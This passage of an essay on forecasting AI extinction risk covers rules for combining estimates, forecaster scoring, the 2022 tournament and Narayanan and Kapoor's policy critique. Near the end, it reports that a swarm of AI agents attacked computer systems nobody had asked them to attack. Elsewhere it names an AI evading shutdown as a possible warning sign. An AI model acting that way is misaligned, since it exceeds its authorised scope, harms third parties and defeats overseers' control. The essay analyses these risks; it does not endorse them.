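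Experts' failure to persuade each other is also weak evidence about which side is right. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Those researchers could usually run an experiment together, but people arguing about extinction in 2100 can't, so it is less surprising when they don't change their minds.

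Scott Alexander's response to the tournament shows how hard it is for an outsider to use such a result. Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, and the tournament's experts and superforecasters gave far lower estimates. Alexander thought it sensible to defer to them until reading McCluskey's account of the discussions, which included familiar objections that Alexander had never found convincing. Alexander settled on 20–25%. Partial deference is reasonable if the recorded arguments are weaker than the forecasters' reputations would suggest, though people usually underrate arguments against their own position.

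A better experiment than the Harvard one would randomly assign listeners to hear the case for extinction risk, the case against it, or both, from equally skilled speakers. If each talk shifted its audience's views by the same amount, the shift would reflect speaking ability. The researchers could also ask all the listeners to forecast AI developments over the following year, then check which talks improved those forecasts.

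## Combining the answers and testing the forecasters

Suppose five experts have exchanged arguments and still disagree. They put the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50%. Three common rules for combining these answers into a single figure give very different results.

| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the answers and divide by five | 12.7% |
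| Median | Take the middle answer | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Convert to odds, multiply, take the fifth root, convert back | 1.7% |

Expressed as odds, the geometric mean of the five answers is

(0.0001 × 0.0040 × 0.0309 × 0.1111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0169,

and 0.0169/1.0169 is about 1.7%. Depending on the rule, a journalist could truthfully report that the experts' average is 13% or that it is under 2%.

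### What each rule assumes

The 50% estimate accounts for about four-fifths of the mean, while the lowest estimate, 0.01%, hardly affects it. If the lowest estimate were one in a million instead, the mean would still be 12.7% and the median would still be 3%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.7%. If it were zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, because it is calculated from the product of all the estimates. Leaving zeros out removes the most skeptical experts and biases the result upward. Replacing them with a tiny number makes the result depend on which number the analyst picks. One in a million gives 0.7%, while one in a trillion gives 0.04%.

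The mean is the right rule if one of the experts is correct and you have no idea which, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues. The mean suited Bates's simulation for the same reason. The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Suppose one surveyor says a house has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another says one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in three million, which makes the house sound safe, but the mean probability is 25%, which is too dangerous for anyone to sleep there.

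The geometric mean works better than the arithmetic mean when an extreme answer reflects real knowledge. If an outsider gives some event a 10% chance and a well-informed insider gives it 0.1%, the geometric mean is about 1%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the geometric mean drops to about 0.3%. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases, so it loses most of the insider's information.

With the geometric mean, you get the same result whether you update on new evidence before or after combining the experts' answers. Suppose all five experts learn of a result that is four times as likely if humanity is headed for extinction as if it is not. The geometric mean gives 6.3% either way. With the ordinary mean, updating the combined figure gives 36.7%, but averaging the experts' updated answers gives only 24.7%. If one expert is right and you don't know which, 36.7% is correct. The new result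 also makes the expert at 50% more credible relative to the one at 0.01%, and giving their updated answers equal weight ignores that.

But a weakness of the geometric mean is that it depends on how the organizers divide up the possible outcomes. Suppose one person gives 10% to extinction, 80% to disempowerment and 10% to neither, and another gives 1%, 1% and 98%. The geometric mean of their extinction answers alone is 3.2%. If you take the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes and rescale the results to add up to 100%, extinction gets 7.3%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% either way.

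The median is hard to manipulate, since one reckless answer can't move it far. But it also doesn't reflect how far away the other answers are. In the example, it would be 3% even if the two most worried experts had both said 99%.

No rule can recover information that the numbers don't contain. For example, three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Every rule above combines 50% and 50% into 50%. But a player holding the king would have said 0%, so the third player must have it, and the correct answer is 100%. Similarly, two AI experts might each know a different reason for worry, so it helps to collect their reasons along with their percentages.

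The rules' past performance is only a modest guide. Ville Satopää and colleagues compared them in 2014 on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. It did even better after a correction that pushed the combined forecast further from 50%, on the theory that individuals are too cautious. For a rare event, though, the correction pushes the forecast toward zero. One version, which raises the odds to the power 2.5, would turn the 1.7% above into 0.004%.

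On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean also did slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule, and brought all three scores down to between 0.116 and 0.122. But that comparison used only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so it can't show which rule works best with an answer of 0.01%.

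If a decision requires a single number for the risk of extinction, the mean seems the most defensible choice. Forecasters who disagree mostly reason from incompatible views of the world, so it is more plausible that one view is roughly right than that a compromise between them is. However, the highest estimate has the most influence on the mean, so the mean should always be reported with the individual answers.

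### The spread in the 2022 answers

Forecasters in the 2022 existential risk tournament disagreed far more widely than a median can show. The 88 superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38%, but their highest answer was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero answer. At least a tenth of them gave a probability below David Thorstad's 0.00002%, the lowest figure among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report. The 29 AI experts were closer together. Apart from two much lower answers, theirs were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. But their answers on extinction by 2030 differed by a factor of roughly ten billion.

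Seven of the 163 participants who answered the question about AI and 2100 gave exactly zero, and six of those seven were superforecasters. Excluding the zeros and converting each remaining answer to a constant annual risk gives a mean of 0.12% a year, a median of 0.013% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.0055%. So the choice of rule changes the result about 22-fold, far more than in the example of five experts.

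Much of the disagreement, which spans a factor of 100 billion, has little practical importance. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would probably support the same policies as someone who puts it at one in a billion, while people at 5% and 50% might not agree on policy. An ordinary scale bunches half the superforecasters together near zero, while a scale where each step multiplies the probability by ten puts 5% and 50% only one step apart. A good report would show the answers on both scales, state how many people said zero and list several percentiles for each group. Readers could then combine the answers by whichever rule suits their purpose.

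### Why track records don't reach extinction

All three rules treat everyone equally, which seems wasteful if some people forecast better than others. In the summer of 2026, Metaculus pitted a team of its professional forecasters against AI forecasting programs. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that could be due to chance. Including all 274 programs, most of which were worse forecasters, widened the gap to 12.08 points.

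Picking the best forecasters requires a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score described earlier. Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score for rare dangers. It is the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier penalties are almost equal, at 0.98 and just under 1, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. Someone who gave it zero would score minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset.

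Neither score works for extinction, because nobody would be left to apply it. If p is a person's real estimate and q the one they report, the Brier rule charges them q² if humanity survives, and nothing if it doesn't. They expect a penalty of

(1 − p)q²,

which is lowest at q = 0 whatever they believe. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes the same problem for an adviser who estimates the chance that a company will go bankrupt, and whom the company will pay only if it survives. A small chance of being scored isn't the problem in itself. If organizers checked one forecast in a hundred at random, honesty would still be the best policy, because the expected penalty would simply shrink by a factor of a hundred. With extinction, the chance of a check depends on the answer.

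### How the 2022 forecasters have done so far

The alternative is to score the same people on questions whose answers can be checked. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had given low probabilities to the results AI achieved. Three of the four outcomes below are scores on standard tests of language models.

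| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had given each of the four outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Multiplying the four ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but all four outcomes depended on how fast AI models improved, so this would count much the same surprise four times. The experts deserve somewhat more trust about AI progress, though the outcomes surprised them too.

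The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

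The median of many participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals failed to beat two simple methods: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The institute's explanation is that many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions also limit what the scores can show about extinction, because someone who always predicts that disasters won't happen will look accurate until one does.

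Accuracy on near-term questions also didn't show which beliefs about extinction to trust. The correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, though with only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, a modest relationship could have gone undetected. Among members of the public, more accurate people tended to give lower risks, but that group forecast much worse than the tournament's participants. Repeating the comparison with only AI questions would be more useful, once the next batch resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

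### Underestimating progress again

Forecasts made since ChatGPT's release have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of these forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

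Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published its models' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September.

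Todd partly blames uncertainty about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, faced the same choice in January 2026. METR measures software tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. The best result was then about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated result of about 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains.

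AI forecasters have the same problem. They now roughly match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

Todd's review also has limits, since much of it concerns Todd's own predictions and Todd selected the rest. It does include forecasts that held up. The most important, which most forecasters made, was that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

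### From faster progress to greater danger

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI progress must also underestimate the risk of extinction. For that to follow, faster progress has to make extinction more likely on the forecaster's own view of how the world works, or else the two estimates must share a mistake. Let f be the probability that powerful AI arrives early, and let r₁ and r₂ be the chances of extinction if it does and if it doesn't. The overall risk is

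f × r₁ + (1 − f) × r₂.

In 2022 the superforecasters gave about a 20% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2050. One of them might have treated that as the chance of an early arrival and put the risk of extinction at 1% in that case and 0.2% otherwise, for a total risk of 0.36%. Raising the chance of an early arrival to 90% would increase the total to 0.92%. The total can't exceed 1% unless the forecaster also changes their mind about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and faster progress on mathematics problems isn't by itself a reason to do that.

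Some evidence supports the premise that faster AI progress adds danger. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel rated a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. The same mistake could also plausibly affect forecasts of both progress and extinction. Skeptics in the institute's 2023 debates relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which would lead them to expect both slow AI progress and a low chance of extinction. If that reasoning has failed several times in forecasting AI progress, they should trust it less in forecasting extinction.

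The record on climate technology makes this less convincing, because the same habit would have helped there. People who are very worried about AI have also underestimated its progress. Cotra and Todd have both spent years urging others to take its risks seriously, so this error doesn't distinguish the worried from the unworried. The skeptics in the 2023 debates already gave a 90% chance to powerful AI by 2100, so faster progress could do little to raise their estimate for the century. They doubted that such an AI would want to kill everyone, or be able to. The forecasts about jobs and economic output were correct, so although AI's abilities grew faster than expected, its effects on the world did not, and extinction would require enormous effects.

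The inference is therefore much stronger for early dates than for late ones. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2030 at about 200 times the superforecasters' figure. The ratio was about 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. The near-term disagreement was probably due in part to different views of when powerful AI would arrive, and the evidence so far has favored the experts on that question. Even a reader who switched from trusting both groups equally to trusting only the experts would raise their estimate for 2100 only from 1.7% (the mean of the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%) to 3%.

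### Paying people to predict one another

Since nobody can score a forecast of extinction, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other groups' answers. Organizers can check those predictions within days. The hope is that people who expect others to think hard about a question will do the same, since the truth is the answer they are most likely to agree on.

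Some evidence supports this on questions with known answers. Lehmann's review of more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check cites an experiment by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events. Scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against the outcome. In the reciprocal-scoring experiment described earlier, participants may have assumed that the superforecasters they were predicting were close to the truth, which would have given them a reason to look for the truth themselves. Two groups of equals who predict each other may have less reason to do so.

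Rewarding agreement can also discourage people from using what only they know. Lehmann gives the example of two players who earn points if they put the same label on a picture. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, an engineer who has seen an alarming unpublished result might believe the risk is 20% but expect the other group's median to be 3%. The winning prediction is then 3%. It is therefore important to ask for people's own beliefs separately, as the tournament did, although the payment then doesn't cover the answer that matters most.

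Experts may not know their colleagues' views well either. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked several groups about the timing of digital minds, meaning computers with experiences, and paid participants partly for predicting their own group's answers. AI research and policy experts predicted on average that their group's median would be 32%, but it was 50%. If they had reported what they thought their peers believed, the survey would have understated their confidence.

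Participants can also coordinate their answers. In a 2014 experiment by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues, people who played a simple game of this kind over many rounds soon learned to give matching false answers, because these paid better than the truth. People who received a flat fee were more honest. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that reciprocal scoring works only if organizers rule out collusion and lazy guessing. Even then, two honest teams may agree because they share a misconception.

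A more elaborate method, the Bayesian truth serum, asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Few participants can follow the mathematics, so organizers usually just tell them that honest answers earn the highest reward. Lehmann finds that this assurance works well by itself. In one experiment, people said they would give away 77% of their earnings, those who had to pay gave 44%, and those who had received the assurance said they would give 47%. It is less clear how much the assurance would help with forecasts of extinction, because most people aren't hiding a well-founded number.

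Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these methods for practical use. But they are worth trying on a random half of the participants in an extinction survey, because the comparison would at least show whether payment changes the answers.

### Watching for early signs

The other substitute is to score forecasts of nearer events that should make extinction more or less likely. Karger and colleagues recommend several indicators that all relate to the long-run danger but overlap little with one another. To rate a possible indicator, they ask skilled forecasters for the probability of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't. The rating is roughly

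(difference between the two average answers) / (typical disagreement within each).

If forecasters' average probability of catastrophe is 20% assuming the event happens and 8% assuming it doesn't, and their individual answers typically differ from those averages by 6 points, the event's rating is 2. A Red Sox win in the World Series would be rated zero, because nobody's forecast of catastrophe depends on it.

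This rating measures what forecasters believe about the connection, and they can all be wrong. In 2022, someone might reasonably have chosen an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad as an early sign that AI was about to transform the economy. The medal came years earlier than most forecasts, but the economy changed little. Good forecasts of the medal would have earned a high score without showing any understanding of its effects. Indicators closer to the danger, such as an AI evading attempts to shut it down, are more relevant, but even a perfect forecast of them would not establish whether anyone would die.

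An event can also be correlated with catastrophe without causing it. If strict new AI laws tend to follow frightening accidents, a forecaster may correctly expect more danger in worlds that have such laws, even though the laws reduce it. Nobody can check this by rerunning history without the laws. According to Alexander, this is why the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a civilization-building strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to find the true probability of each outcome, then compare it with the forecasts. The same method could test people's forecasts of rare disasters, such as the destruction of a player's civilization. It would show whether people who predict the next few turns well are any better at predicting how the game ends. Unlike real history, though, a game has fixed rules that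 forecasters can learn.

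## Deciding whether the numbers should guide policy

If nobody can score a forecast of extinction, it is unclear whether a government should use one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that it shouldn't in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that academics may want to make such forecasts and that companies may use them for their own decisions, but they object to governments restricting people's freedom because of them.

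### Reasons that the public can check

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability has no authority by itself. If two strangers told you there was an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for their evidence. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore the odds, but a government has to justify its laws because people can't ignore those. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their examples is restricting open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The restrictions would burden people who rely on those models in order to prevent a disaster they may not believe in, so the government has to be able to tell them where its probability came from.

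They see only three ways to do that. One is an inductive estimate, which extrapolates from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. But they think no past case is similar enough to extinction by AI.

A deductive estimate follows from a reliable model of how something works. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes works out that a suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and from this he puts the chance of catching him at exactly two-thirds. Scientists can similarly estimate the risk from asteroids by combining records of small impacts with the physics of large ones. Nobody has such a model for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when powerful AI will arrive by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain, but even a correct date wouldn't show whether people could control it.

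That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found speculation instead of quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI accidentally wiped out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Carlsmith's six probabilities also rest on his own judgment.

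Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record hardly shows whether they exaggerate rare dangers, though people often trust a forecaster who gives no reasons but has a good record. They imagine two forecasters who know and report the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the two forecasters answer different questions. The better forecaster would have a 95% chance of being ahead only after about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score.

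Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both scores in much the same way, and about 100,000 questions are enough with either score. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, the better forecaster's average lead in the logarithmic score is about 0.0025 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The number of questions needed is then

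(1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives 95% confidence. So it is possible to detect this kind of exaggeration, though it would take a very unusual tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection still applies, because a forecaster who is good at predicting rare floods may be bad at predicting what a superintelligence would do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how officials interpret the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would use that term only for someone whose number was about a thousand times lower. They think experts are expressing vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and policymakers are then taking only a vague sense of fear from them.

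An official who took these probability estimates literally might do harm. Even a 1% chance of billions of deaths is a large enough expected loss that it seems to justify stopping AI development. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, a tiny probability can justify almost anything, as in Pascal's wager. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. They recommend policies that work across a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible".

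### What they have recommended since

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, proposed "no regret" policies, including research funding, early warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and more technical expertise in government. It added that a policy's effects can be as uncertain as the danger. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave society depending on a single line of defense. In September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) urged institutions to prepare to adapt quickly instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

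They took a less absolute position in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They grant that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they want a stronger justification for any policy that takes effect before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for it, or bypasses the normal process of government. An emergency order that stopped a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would do all three. They also admit that the US government has done little to build up the defenses they prefer.

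One of their own recommendations makes sense under only some of the estimates. In 2025 they advised governments to promote competition and open models, cautiously, while acknowledging that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They may be right, but their advice also relies on a forecast, because it assumes that an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely enough to justify the risk.

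RAND has proposed that the United States try harder to keep all its policy options open. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the country would spend money now on AI safety, emergency plans, regulatory expertise and technology for verifying possible agreements. With these tools, the government could impose strict limits later if the danger turned out to be large, and would have lost relatively little if it didn't.

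### Uncertainty in both directions

Readers of the 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. They asked why a policy has to be helpful if the risk is negligible but doesn't have to be helpful if the risk is high. One reader returned to the example of the aliens, arguing that if a spaceship landed tomorrow, there would be no data for estimating the danger, but most people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the public until it knew more.

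Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this. They hold that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom, so high estimates need a defense that low ones don't. This is a view about who should bear the risk, and people who want restrictions can make a similar argument. A company that builds a superintelligence exposes everyone to whatever danger there is, including people who reasonably put the chance of extinction at 20% and never agreed to take it. Those people could demand that the government justify allowing the project. I don't think the principle of public justification can settle the matter alone, since reasonable people can reject either restricting the project or allowing it.

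Defenders of forecasting point out that people who avoid vague numbers usually end up using even vaguer words. In September 2026, Paul Christiano warned of "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor. One reader might take "meaningful" to mean 2% and another 40%, and "negligible" is no clearer.

Numbers also make it easier to catch inconsistencies. Suppose someone gives a one in a million chance of extinction by AI, and a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day. If the attack would make them raise their estimate of extinction above one in 10,000, their original estimate was too low.

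Forecasts of unusual events can also be useful. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By February 11, thirteen days before the invasion, they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators were still ruling out an invasion. This is good evidence that seeming unique is not enough reason to refuse to forecast an event. It is much weaker evidence that extinction forecasts are useful, because there have been many wars and everyone soon learned whether Russia would invade.

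Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that policy always involves betting on guesses. Anyone deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unacknowledged guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply collect researchers' numbers.

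AI Impacts' surveys seem useful for policy even if every probability in them is wrong, because a government that had assumed nobody working in AI was worried would have to reconsider. Grace doesn't ask for action based on the exact numbers, but says they often justify urgent, more careful analysis.

### Finding the probability that would change the decision

A policymaker may not need to know whether the risk is 1% or 20%. It can be enough to work out the probability at which the best choice changes, and then ask whether the risk is above or below it. Let p be the chance of extinction without the policy, f the share of that risk the policy would remove, L the loss if extinction happens and C the net cost of the policy. The policy is worth adopting if p × f × L is greater than C, so the threshold is

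p* = C / (f × L).

The probability p should describe a world without the policy. If astronomers were certain that governments would deflect an approaching asteroid, they would put the chance of an impact near zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a low p(doom) because they expect strict regulation can't use that estimate as an argument against regulation.

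As a rough example, we can value each of eight billion lives at $1 million and leave out future generations. That value is low, since US agencies use more than $10 million for an American life. L is then $8,000 trillion. The costs and effects in the table are invented.

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing and incident reporting | $20 billion | 1% | 0.025% |
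| Ten-year halt to frontier AI | $100 trillion | 25% | 5% |
| The same halt, widely evaded | $100 trillion | 5% | 25% |
| The same halt, if it increases the risk | $100 trillion | Below zero | None |

Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both support the testing program. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 15 times the threshold, so further argument about the probability would be a waste of time. The program may also be worth having for other reasons. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts want tighter oversight because of incidents that have already happened. If preventing such incidents saves at least as much as the program costs, the net cost, C, is zero or less, and the program is worth having at any probability of extinction.

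The same two people should disagree about the ten-year halt, because one's estimate of 1% is below the 5% threshold and the other's estimate of 20% is above it. An official who trusts them equally could take the mean, 10.5%, and support the halt. If the official instead used the geometric mean of their odds, the result would be 4.8%, just below the threshold, and the official would reject the halt. When estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, the choice of averaging rule can decide the policy, so officials should explain which rule they used and why.

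The table also shows that another disputed number may matter more than p. If many developers evade the halt, neither person should support it. If a halt makes extinction more likely, no estimate of the risk can justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions would probably make extinction more likely, partly because fewer outside researchers could study the most capable systems. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% would learn more from testing that claim than from hearing another person's p(doom).

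The threshold also depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. At $10 million per life, the threshold for the first version of the halt falls from 5% to 0.5%, and both people should support it. Including all possible future people would push the threshold close to zero, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about Pascal's wager. A threshold gives people affected by the policy specific assumptions to challenge, though it doesn't remove these disagreements.

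### When a guess looks like a measurement

Evan Hubinger introduced his estimate in September 2026 with "I personally think". The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left out those words and the ten-year limit. A headline about an engineer's calculation of the chance that a dam will collapse would have the same form, so a reader could easily assume that Anthropic had measured something. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* described some experts inside the labs who "privately fear a double-digit risk" of extinction within a decade, although Hubinger had given his estimate publicly and under his own name.

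Shendruk wrote that the percentage sounds "like he knows something we don't", and readers have to trust the speaker's reputation because there is no method to examine. That is a fair criticism of how people use the number, but the number still has meaning, because it is newsworthy that the person leading alignment research at a major AI company believes this. Some of the p(doom) values in Shendruk's table convey little. The table lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at ">0%", which is compatible with almost any opinion.

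In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complained that the media rarely separate the true parts of Jacob Coxon's warning from the speculative ones, or what Coxon is in a position to know from what is outside his expertise. Coxon could say what many colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic believed, but their believing it does not show that they were right.

Anyone reporting an estimate should name the outcome in plain words instead of writing "doom". They should give the deadline and any conditions, such as whether the forecaster assumed that someone would build a superintelligence or that governments would intervene. Benthall complains that "AI" alone is too imprecise a name for the hazard, so it helps to say which systems the forecaster had in mind. A report also needs the range of answers, who gave them and how many people declined. For the 2023 survey, that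 takes four sentences:

AI Impacts asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, without specifying a time frame. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%. Forty-seven percent answered 10% or more. About 15% of the researchers contacted for the whole survey took part.

A headline has less room but can still include the most important qualifications. "Anthropic researcher's guess: over 10% chance AI kills everyone by 2036" is about as long as the CBS headline, and it includes both the word "guess" and the year the forecast period ends.

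## Whether not knowing the harm is a reason for precautionary research

Forecasters usually can't say how superintelligent AI would cause extinction, so even an accurately reported estimate of the risk may give a government nothing specific to prevent. Critics often conclude that there is nothing to act on yet. Some AI researchers conclude instead that research has to start now, because it may be too late by the time anyone can describe the harm.

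The best-known public warning also doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The statement doesn't specify whether mitigation means studying AI or restricting it, either. These omissions probably made it easier for people with different views to sign. The press release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which goes further than the signatories did, since they agreed only on how much priority the risk should get.

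### The argument in steps

The case for starting early has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Human extinction would be an extreme loss, and nobody could reverse it.
2. Informed people do not rule out that superintelligent AI would cause it.
3. It may be impossible to say how it would happen until it is too late to prevent.
4. Research that could reduce the danger is cheap beside what is at stake.
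5. So research should start before anyone can describe the harm.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is a much weaker claim than a forecast, since people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both accept it.

The argument depends on the third premise, because without it people could wait until someone described the harm. Manufacturers had sold chlorofluorocarbons for more than 40 years when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained in 1974 how these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Nobody needed a research program in 1930 on harms from refrigerants that no one had yet described, because Molina and Rowland described the harm in time for governments to act.

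AI might leave less time for research, since its methods may be unpredictable and its abilities may grow quickly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. If that is right, the time between the first sign of this danger and the need for a defense is shorter than many research projects take. But the incident is also evidence against the third premise, because a mild version of the harm appeared first and engineers could study it.

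The premise that we don't know the harm can also be too strong to justify precautionary research. If nobody could recognize the danger in time, however hard they looked, research meant to spot it would fail too. The argument works only if people can't describe the harm today, but starting research now would let them find it, or build a general defense against it, sooner than if they waited.

Monitoring can sometimes detect a harm that nobody has yet described. In 1981 the US Centers for Disease Control noticed unusual requests for a drug against a rare pneumonia, and it published the first report on AIDS about two years before anyone isolated the virus. Its staff were watching for anything odd and had no description of AIDS to look for. However, the virus had been spreading for decades by then, so even a good monitoring system found it late.

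Being unable to describe how a technology would cause harm is not itself evidence that it is dangerous, since the same is true of harmless technologies. Any reason for worry has to come from the second premise. The missing description affects only how early research should start.

The conclusion applies only to research. By the threshold formula given earlier, with each life valued at $1 million, a $10 billion program that removed a thousandth of the risk would be worth its cost at any probability above about 0.13%, while the ten-year halt in the same example needed a probability of 5%. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who would reject the halt, recommend funding research. An argument for restricting development because the harm is unknown needs further premises about whether the restriction would work, what it would cost and who would bear that cost.

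### Precautionary principles and their conditions

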